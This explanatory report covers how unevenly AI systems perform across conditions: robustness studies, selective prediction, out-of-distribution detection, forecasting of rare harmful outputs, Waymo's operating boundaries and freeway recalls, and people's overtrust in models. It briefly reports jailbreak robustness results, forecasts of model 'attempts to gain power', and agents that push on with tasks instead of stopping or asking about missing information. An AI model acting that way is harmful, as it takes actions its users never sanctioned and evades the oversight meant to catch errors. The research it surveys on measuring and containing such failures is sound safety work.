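| ANLI, fixed language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
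| ImageNet-A, fixed photographs that earlier models found difficult | 97.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model break its rules) written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| Small changes to an image, calculated to fool the model | −41.8% |

More capable models did much better on fixed collections of difficult examples, but no better against attacks. Rapid progress on Humanity's Last Exam fits this pattern, because it is also a fixed collection of questions that earlier models failed. A high correlation between scores in familiar and new conditions doesn't mean that models stop doing worse in new conditions. Image-recognition models still did worse in new conditions, even though their scores lay along a line.

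In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), researchers at the safety research organization FAR.AI trained language models of different sizes for jobs such as spotting spam, then added ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the input to cause a mistake. Larger models resisted these attacks somewhat better, but random differences in training sometimes mattered more than a tenfold difference in size.

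Size helped much more once the researchers trained the models on examples of successful attacks. Larger models learned from fewer examples and became more robust. Of the models trained on a weak attack, only the larger ones also resisted a stronger attack of a different kind. Larger models took proportionally more compute to train, so part of this advantage might disappear if smaller models got the same amount. Most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

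Newer work suggests that capability helps, but less on difficult tasks. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from size. It analyzes simplified models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and finds that the largest task shift they can tolerate grows with the square root of their capacity, so tolerating twice the shift takes four times the capacity. Results from tests on 21 existing language models were broadly consistent with this, though the benefit tapered off in models with very many layers. The exact rule applies only to the simplified models.

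Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures become more or less random as models improve. They had models answer each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around it. If a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias, but if it picks a different wrong option every time, a lot of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

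In one family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is variance. The larger model's answers vary less, but variance makes up 40% of its error, compared with 25% for the small model. It fails less often, but a larger share of its failures are the random kind that a single test run can't reveal.

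Failures also tended to be more random when models reasoned for longer. Even on the same question, attempts with more reasoning than usual had a larger share of error that was random than shorter attempts did, at similar accuracy. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share, and combining several answers also reduced it, so this pattern doesn't mean that customers should turn reasoning down. A long chain of reasoning may just be a sign that an attempt is going badly.

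*FormInv* (2026) found a similar split between easier and harder problems when it tested nine models on reworded mathematical theorems. On theorems that the models judged correctly 86% to 96% of the time, the more accurate models were also much more stable under rewording. On a harder set, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, that relationship no longer held, and rewording caused serious problems for all nine. The two models trained to reason at length were the most stable on the harder set but had no such advantage on the easier one. A company that finds its model stable on routine work should therefore also test it on difficult cases.

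### Which gaps have narrowed

Comparing old and new models on Humanity's First Exam can exaggerate progress. If two equally good models each fail 5% of simple questions, but different ones, a test containing only questions the older model failed will make the newer one look vastly better. GPT-5.5, one of the models used to choose the questions, has a floor of 51.7%. Some of the difference between that and GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% must come from this effect.

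Models released after the team finished choosing questions allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the floor for three pairs of these models at high reasoning effort, overall and by question type.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics and rules | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% | 51.0 |
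| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% | 18.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 9.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 71.6% | 66.7% | 22.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% | 27.6 |

All three companies raised the overall floor. The Claude and GPT models also became more even across types of question, mostly because they improved at space and vision, where they had been weakest. Gemini 4 Carbon improved most in mathematics and became slightly less even than Gemini 4 Argon. The reasoning category has only 18 families, so a change of a few points there means little. The test's maximum score also compresses the differences between the best scores, as it does in the jaggedness index. But Claude Fable's gain of about 32 points on vision is far too large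 to be due to chance.

Some of the failures in these figures are refusals, in which a provider's safety filter blocks a harmless question. A refusal is usually less hazardous than a confident wrong answer. Refusals and other missing answers don't explain Claude Fable's improvement, because its two overall scores would be 54.7% and 76.9% even if all of them were counted as correct.

An upgrade can still make a system less reliable. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's overall floor is 74.3%, compared with 80.9% for the older GPT-6 Astra. That difference is within the margin of error, but on mathematics and rules the newer model scores 57.2% and the older one 91.7%. The newer model wrote an average of only 14 tokens of reasoning at this setting, compared with 65 for the older one. If a company chose low effort to save money and then switched models without retesting, its system could become much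 less reliable on the tasks that reasoning helps with.

The evidence on agents is out of date, because the newest models Rabanser and colleagues studied are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting each new model on anything earlier agents couldn't do, since abilities missing from one generation have often appeared in the next. The slow rise in reliability up to mid-2026 is a reason not to assume that agents have caught up, but it isn't evidence that the newest ones still lag.

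Kelly and colleagues expect the standard for basic competence to keep rising until people count on models to do difficult mathematics or programming without mistakes. By that standard, a model could have none of today's weak spots and still have a large gap between what it can do once and what it does every time.

Tests with clear right answers also miss some remaining weaknesses. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year with at most 20 minutes of human work a month. It compared 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and designed a newsletter to tell equipment sellers about upcoming projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of business students. But the model seemed to assume that the infrastructure to run the business would be easy to build, and Mollick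 stopped the experiment before any customers could pay for something that might not work.

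## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and keeping the system out of them

A system that performs poorly in some conditions can still be safe if it is kept out of them. The skin-check app could decline to judge a photograph that looks unlike its training data, or send it to a dermatologist, but either response requires the app to detect each difficult photograph as it arrives. Its maker could also sell the app only to clinics, so that home photographs never reach it. This doesn't require detection, but the maker has to know beforehand which conditions cause trouble.

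### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when it is confident enough:

1. For each input, the system produces an answer and a confidence score, such as the probability it gives to that answer.
2. The operator chooses a threshold.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system's answer stands. Otherwise the case goes to a person.
4. Using examples with known answers, the operator measures the *coverage*, which is the share of cases the system accepts, and the error rate on those accepted cases.

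Suppose the app judges 1,000 photographs and gets 120 wrong. These invented figures show what different thresholds would do.

| Threshold | Photographs accepted | Coverage | Mistakes among them | Error on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12.0% |
| 0.70 | 850 | 85% | 45 | 5.3% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 70% | 15 | 2.1% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

With a threshold of 0.70, the system refers 150 photographs to a dermatologist and avoids 75 mistakes, or one for every two referrals (assuming the dermatologist is always right). Raising the threshold to 0.85 avoids one more mistake for every five extra referrals, and raising it again to 0.95 avoids one for every 20. A threshold of 0.95 is worth using only if a mistake is more than 20 times as bad as a referral.

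Only the order of the scores matters for this trade-off. If the app's scores were too high but still ranked the photographs the same way, the operator could get the same results with higher thresholds. Discrimination therefore determines how good the trade-off can be. Calibration matters when the operator has no labeled examples and has to assume that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being correct. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring both wherever a threshold determines whether a system acts or escalates.

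Researchers found that language models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice answers after their initial training on text. The later training that turns such a model into an assistant damaged the calibration, but the probabilities still helped to predict which answers were correct. An operator could therefore use them for selective prediction after setting the threshold on labeled examples.

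A threshold that works in one set of conditions can fail in another. Suppose 100 more photographs arrive from phones that smooth people's skin. The app gets half of them wrong but scores every one above 0.95. At the highest threshold, it now accepts 600 photographs and gets 55 wrong, so its error rate on accepted photographs rises from 1.0% to 9.2%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs are common in modern networks.

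### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* tries to catch unfamiliar inputs by scoring how familiar each one looks and rejecting those below a threshold. Some detectors use the highest probability the network assigns to any class as the score. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from its representations of the training images, or compare statistics from several of the network's layers.

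Krumpl and colleagues tested the common assumption that more accurate networks are also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They took 56 copies of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, paired each with 21 detectors, and tested every pairing on eight collections of unfamiliar images. Their main measure is the chance that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

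Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the network with the original training method, and then got slightly worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The improvement is hard to interpret because most of the less accurate networks were trained on images altered to fool them, which may itself affect detection. Still, in the study, raising accuracy above about 76% did not improve detection.

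Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training techniques, such as blending pairs of images, that raise accuracy but also make the network's internal responses to familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The overlap made some detectors much worse and hardly affected others, and no detector was best for every network. A company that retrains its network to be more accurate should therefore retest its detector.

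The study covers images of things outside the network's categories, for which every available answer is wrong. A mole photographed at home is a familiar kind of thing, but the conditions are unfamiliar, and a detector that spots images from outside the categories may miss it.

Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 160 correct alarms and 490 false ones. About three quarters of the inputs sent to human reviewers are therefore familiar ones that the system would mostly have got right. The two-system example left out this extra review work.

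### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator may only need to know whether a system is reliable enough to use in a new place. This can be hard to judge because a new hospital, for example, may have 10,000 X-rays but no correct diagnoses to compare with the system's answers.

An operator can use a network's confidence to estimate its accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the network is right about 88% of familiar X-rays. The operator finds the confidence level that the network exceeds on 88% of those X-rays. If it exceeds that level on only 70% of a new hospital's X-rays, its estimated accuracy there is 70%. Another method is to measure how often several models agree, because agreement and accuracy often fall together.

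*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 sets of new conditions. A method counted as effective on a set if the rank correlation between its ordering of the models and their true accuracy was above 0.7. The table gives some of the results.

| New conditions | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage, such as noise | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
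| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumor images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had used most, but much worse on many natural changes. Because the correlation is negative for the last group in the table, a hospital that used the agreement method to choose a model for that group would tend to choose one of the less accurate ones.

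Yu and colleagues blame shortcuts for the worst failures. In one collection of portraits, most blond people were women, so networks learned to use sex as a clue to hair color and classified blond men as not blond with high confidence. Because the shortcut distorts both the answer and the confidence, a method based on confidence can't detect the error. When the team divided another collection by the kind of object shown, which created groups without a shortcut, the five methods they tried mostly worked.

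These results are about ranking models. A method could put every model in the right order and still overestimate all of them by 20 points, so a hospital can't tell from a high correlation alone whether a model is good enough.

### Predicting failures question by question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes predicting failures by rating each question's demands and each model's abilities on the same scales, rather than relying on the model's own confidence.

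For example, a question about drug doses might need level 4 arithmetic and level 2 medical knowledge. A model with level 3 arithmetic and level 5 medical knowledge will probably get it wrong, and the user can see from the scales that arithmetic is the reason. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from past results how such levels relate to success and predicts whether the model will answer each new question correctly. It also accounts for how hard the answer is to guess, since even a weak model can guess the answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time.

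Unlike the jaggedness index, the levels don't depend on a comparison group of people. They also apply to tests the assessor has never encountered, because someone can rate the new questions on the same scales. The paper reports high predictive power for new questions of familiar kinds and for new tasks and benchmarks.

This could make an uneven model much more predictable, but probably not for every kind of unevenness. When leading models failed in Humanity's First Exam, they usually missed only one of four close variants, which should all get nearly the same ratings. An assessor that uses only the ratings would have difficulty predicting which variant a model will miss.

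### Forecasting rare failures

If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test queries, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each query is to produce a bad behavior, even if the query didn't produce it when tried. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so testers can detect a risk far below one in a thousand without waiting for the behavior to occur. The paper found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

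Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-ten-million chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The developer can then fix the problem before release, or at least decide how closely to monitor for it.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts held up for as many as 1,000 times more queries than they had tested, across several kinds of behavior, including help with chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power. But the forecasts only cover more queries of the same kind. If people start using a model for something the test queries didn't resemble, the riskiest query may be much worse than the trend suggests.

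### Asking for help

An agent that takes many actions in a row has to notice when conditions are unfamiliar, and then stop or ask before it does something irreversible. It can't just hand one photograph to a person, as an image classifier can.

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on trial and error, which is unsuitable when a single error can be catastrophic. Researchers have designed an algorithm that can ask a mentor instead, and proved that over time its performance approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. The total number of questions can still keep growing. For example, an agent that asked 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million would have cut its rate from 1% to 0.1%, but its total would have grown tenfold. A related algorithm works without a mentor by falling back on a safe action, such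 as doing nothing, but its proof needs stronger assumptions.

Getting agents to notice that they need help has been harder. When researchers tried this in video games, sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors did worse than a simple rule to ask for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. The test levels differed only subtly from the training levels, with familiar objects in different places. The rule works because being stuck is a sign of failure however the level looks, but it wouldn't help if an agent's first mistake did serious damage, such as deleting a database.

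Language model agents also tend to continue with a task when they should stop or ask a question. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) cites a test in which tasks left out a piece of information that a sensible employee would ask about. Success rates fell sharply because the agents didn't ask. In another experiment, researchers simply told agents that they could quit and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The agents could evidently recognize some of the danger but hadn't been acting on it.

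### How Waymo draws its boundary

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a company keeping an AI system out of conditions it can't handle. Waymo runs them in 15 US cities, and each taxi has an operating domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive.

California requires companies to define an autonomous vehicle's operational design domain by such things as area, road type, speed and weather. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog inside the mapped area. It mainly excludes driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road. Waymo can tighten these limits at any time, for instance during certain hours or in bad weather. A taxi that meets conditions outside its limits should bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop at the roadside.

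Waymo's operating domain started much smaller. Skorburg describes the first deployments, which had safety drivers and kept to Phoenix suburbs with new roads, a regular grid and reliable sunshine. Driving there produced the data Waymo needed to train better systems, which could then drive in more difficult places.

Waymo still expands in stages. It first drives in a new city with a specialist in the car, then without one but with only employees as passengers, and finally with the public. In July 2026 it announced the employee stage for Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas and Tampa. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Keeping a taxi out of snow is harder than keeping it within a city limit because snow can start during a ride.

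It isn't obvious how a self-driving car company should decide that it is ready to expand. It could track how often its test cars leave autonomous mode, but a trend in that rate can be hard to establish. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyzes California's records from December 2017 to November 2019, when Waymo's rate per mile fell by about 2% a month. After accounting for the clustering of these events, the analysis can't distinguish that decline from no change.

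### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
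| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Three is a small number, but even nine crashes would be about 84% below the human figure.

Waymo's record is quite even across cities. Its injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The record is less even across types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% rarer and made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, so some of the front-to-rear crashes were presumably other drivers hitting a taxi from behind.

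These are the company's own calculations, though the crash reports behind them are public and reporting is mandatory. An earlier Waymo analysis, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions, including 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Human drivers report fewer of their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure using a national estimate, which may not suit every city. Waymo doesn't correct the figure for serious crashes.

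The record also can't separate the effect of good driving from that of a well-chosen boundary. Analysts in Quartz (2026) point out that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Nobody tests them on unmapped roads to measure how much worse they would do. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble.

### The trouble with freeways

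Waymo opened freeway rides to some paying passengers in November 2025. It had tested them for more than a year with employees and their guests, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). In May 2026 it stopped these rides because several taxis had driven into sections closed for construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes taxis driving straight past ramp-closure signs. Waymo issued a recall in June, and its taxis began returning to freeways in July, as Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

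It happened again on November 5, when three Waymo taxis entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, a taxi tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, both for entering closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

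A boundary is least dependable when the system has to detect it using an ability it is weak in. Waymo's written domain includes freeways and doesn't mention construction. A dispatcher can look up a city limit or a snow forecast without relying on the taxi's perception. But a lane closure may be only an hour old, so the taxi often has to recognize the cones and signs itself, which is the skill it lacked.

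By November, Waymo had known about the weak spot for six months and had already tried to fix it. The failures had therefore become more predictable, but the hazard remained. Waymo and the regulator removed it within days by taking freeways out of the system's operating domain, while rides on ordinary streets continued. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident. California wants proof that the system can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets the taxis back onto freeways.

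### Boundaries for language tasks

Waymo first restricted its cars to easy roads and added harder ones later. Skorburg contrasts this with language model agents, which companies release to the public with a huge range of abilities and much less reliability. A general chatbot accepts almost any request from the day it is released.

It would be difficult to restrict a chatbot in the same way, because nobody knows how to divide language tasks so that the weak ones fall into clearly bounded groups. An operator can forbid medical questions, but Humanity's First Exam suggests that many failures depend on a particular picture or wording rather than the topic, which makes them more like the lane closures than the city limit. Checking whether a request belongs to a permitted topic also takes a language model, which may fail on the same wording.

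A system with a narrow job is easier to keep within familiar conditions. A company that uses a model only to fill in one standard form can test it on a large sample of real cases and send anything that isn't that form to a person. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends writing down an agent's intended users, expected inputs, tools and likely attacks, and treating the test results as valid only while those stay the same. The paper also counts it as a success when a system stops or asks for human review because its reasoning is incomplete, although this would count as a failure under ordinary accuracy scoring.

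Operators can also restrict an agent's actions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes giving an agent instructions as detailed as a junior employee's, but trusting it no more than an unknown piece of software. A separate program, which the agent can't change, checks each action against a list of permitted tools and targets, and some actions need a person's approval. A rule against deleting files, for example, is easy to enforce because doing so doesn't require understanding the task. Such limits reduce the hazard but don't make the agent more predictable, since it may still fail at anything it is allowed to do.

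Companies already do much of this. Skorburg cites interviews and surveys of more than a hundred people who build agents for real use. Of the deployed agents that the researchers could measure, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and nearly half take fewer than five. Three quarters of the teams rely mainly on people to check the work. Designers chose these limits, giving up some of the agents' autonomy for reliability. This arrangement is closer to Waymo's early years, with a safety driver in the car, than to its driverless service, and it works only as well as the people doing the checking.

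## How people misjudge where a system will fail

People usually decide which tasks to give an AI system, and which of its answers to check, by generalizing from the answers they have already seen, as they would with a colleague. A person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, so one good answer from a person is evidence about many other questions. The same reasoning can lead people to give an uneven system work it can't do.

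*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but a user who tries both may conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and that the second is good at mathematics in general. If the user then gives the first model only arithmetic and the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first will make no mistakes and the second will get a third of its questions wrong.

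Exams rely on the same kind of inference. As The Yale Review points out, the designers of the bar exam could assume that candidates hadn't memorized large parts of the internet. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of legal ability for a language model than for a person.

### Predicting one answer from another

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey of how people generalize. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the team increasingly chose pairs that were likely to produce one.

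They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to estimate what people would believe about eight models after seeing each one answer a single question. If *b* is the estimated belief that a model will get the next question right, the model scores

*b* if it gets the question right, and α(1 − *b*) if it gets it wrong.

The weight α represents how much a mistake matters. An α of 1 suits a user who will rely on the model when at least 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure. The team divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached. The table gives some of the results.

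| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was very large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models on tasks where the models fail.

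The reversal is small, though, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. At 99%, nearly all of a model's score comes from how much people doubt its wrong answers, and dividing by the model's own maximum removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. So GPT-4's low score means that people would be slightly less suspicious of its wrong answers than of Alpaca's, though they might still receive far fewer wrong answers from GPT-4.

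A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the mechanism more directly. Respondents judged answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether each came from a person or a language model. They used much the same reasoning for both. When they were more confident that a person would get the next question right, the person usually did better. Their confidence was less clearly related to the models' accuracy.

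*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related error, found by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in which people project their own sense of what is difficult onto a language model, even where it doesn't apply. The interface may encourage this. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence.

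### Trust that carries over between tasks

The models in the survey are long out of date, but it was mainly about people, and a newer experiment found that people still generalize too readily. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three kinds of task with the same simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right about 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten tasks of each kind, in varying order, and saw the correct answer every time.

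Their trust carried over from one kind of task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the first task believing the assistant was 90% accurate would therefore start the second with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished believing it was 30% accurate.

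Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That is a little strict. Real models that are good at one thing are often good at others, so a user who knows nothing about a model should learn something from its first task. But ten answers with feedback should then have corrected the starting belief, and participants were slow to let them. For an ideal reasoner, each answer should change the belief by

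(result − current belief) / (*n* + *t*),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of past answers that the starting belief is worth, and *t* counts the answers seen so far. Suppose a user starts out 70% confident, and that belief is worth five answers. One mistake should reduce it by 0.7/6, to about 58%. Participants moved about half as far as they should have, which in this case would leave them at about 64%.

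People may also be slow to notice that an AI has separate strengths and weaknesses. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) is the journal version of the study that introduced the word "jagged". It reports an experiment on how professionals do realistic work with an uneven system. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

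About half of the consultants completed 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well. The other consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without much human guidance.

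| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the shoe tasks, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct brand recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence and persuasiveness of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Minutes spent on the recommendation | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 also finished 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster. On the brand task, they did worse than colleagues who had no AI, although they were free to ignore GPT-4's answers. The prompting advice evidently didn't teach consultants when to distrust GPT-4, and it seems to have made them do even worse, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is only weakly significant.

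GPT-4 also made the wrong recommendations harder to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated wrong recommendations about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher if the consultant had used GPT-4. These averaged around 7 out of 10, compared with 5.95 for correct recommendations written without AI. A manager who judged by the quality of the argument would have tended to pick a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 over a correct one written without AI.

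The experiment included only one task beyond GPT-4's ability, so it measures how much damage such a task can do but not how often one comes up. It also recorded the consultants' answers and working times but not their beliefs about GPT-4, so over-reliance is the researchers' interpretation, though the shorter working times are consistent with it. Newer models may well solve the brand task. According to the paper, any task may come within reach when a new model appears.

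### Errors on easy questions

People could avoid most of these mistakes if AI failed only on questions that look hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether it does, using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday tasks such as reformatting a list. The team rated each question's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong, and asked each question in 15 wordings.

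Models made more errors on questions that people considered harder. But no model family was safe to rely on at any level of difficulty, however low. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. A user who had watched a model add 50-digit numbers might reasonably start using it as a calculator, and then find that it couldn't add 3,913 and 92.

Newer models also avoided fewer questions. Suppose an old model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 45 and gets 15 wrong, while its successor answers 70 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The successor is far more useful, but somebody has to catch nearly twice as many wrong answers. The people whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check answers often accepted wrong ones as right. They were dependable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

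The newer models were right more often overall, but they were less reliable in the sense that their wrong answers were harder to anticipate and looked more like right ones. All 32 models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used long reasoning or outside tools. Zhou and colleagues describe the same faults in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in examples published with the paper, but selected examples can't show how common a fault is.

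In Humanity's First Exam, a newer study of 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found that models declined to commit to a definite answer in only about 4% of their wrong answers. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, the mistake was easy to overlook because the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A language model labeled the answers, so these percentages are approximate. Still, they suggest that newer models make the same kind of confident, plausible errors that Zhou and colleagues found in older ones, though much less often on simple questions.

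Kelly and colleagues also compared human and model accuracy across 19 categories of question. The rank correlation was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. The models' weakest categories included counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest for people.

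That result is striking for anyone who uses their own sense of difficulty to guess where a model will fail, but it comes from questions that were all written to make models fail. In a category where models are strong, a question may have to be awkward to make one fail, and awkward questions are probably harder for people too, which could explain part of the negative correlation. The human testers also answered 315 candidate questions, while the models' scores come from the 136 that survived later checks. With only 19 categories, the uncertainty is also large. No one asked the testers to predict how models would do, so the correlation doesn't measure misplaced trust.

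The result from Humanity's First Exam is consistent with the earlier finding that harder questions produce more errors. Zhou and colleagues compared questions ranging from trivial to nearly impossible, while nearly everything in Humanity's First Exam is meant to be easy. Within that narrow range, difficulty for humans didn't predict model errors. Models correctly answered 89% of the questions that all four human testers got right, and 93% of those that only three did.

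### Misplaced trust in deployment

Lawyers in New York once submitted legal briefs citing six cases that a language model had invented, a mistake they would have caught by looking the cases up. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives the incident as an example of how believable such inventions can be. When a human colleague writes a fluent brief with properly formatted citations, it is safe to assume that the cases are real, because someone with that much legal training is unlikely to invent them. The same assumption isn't safe with a language model, which can write a fluent, properly formatted brief about cases that don't exist.

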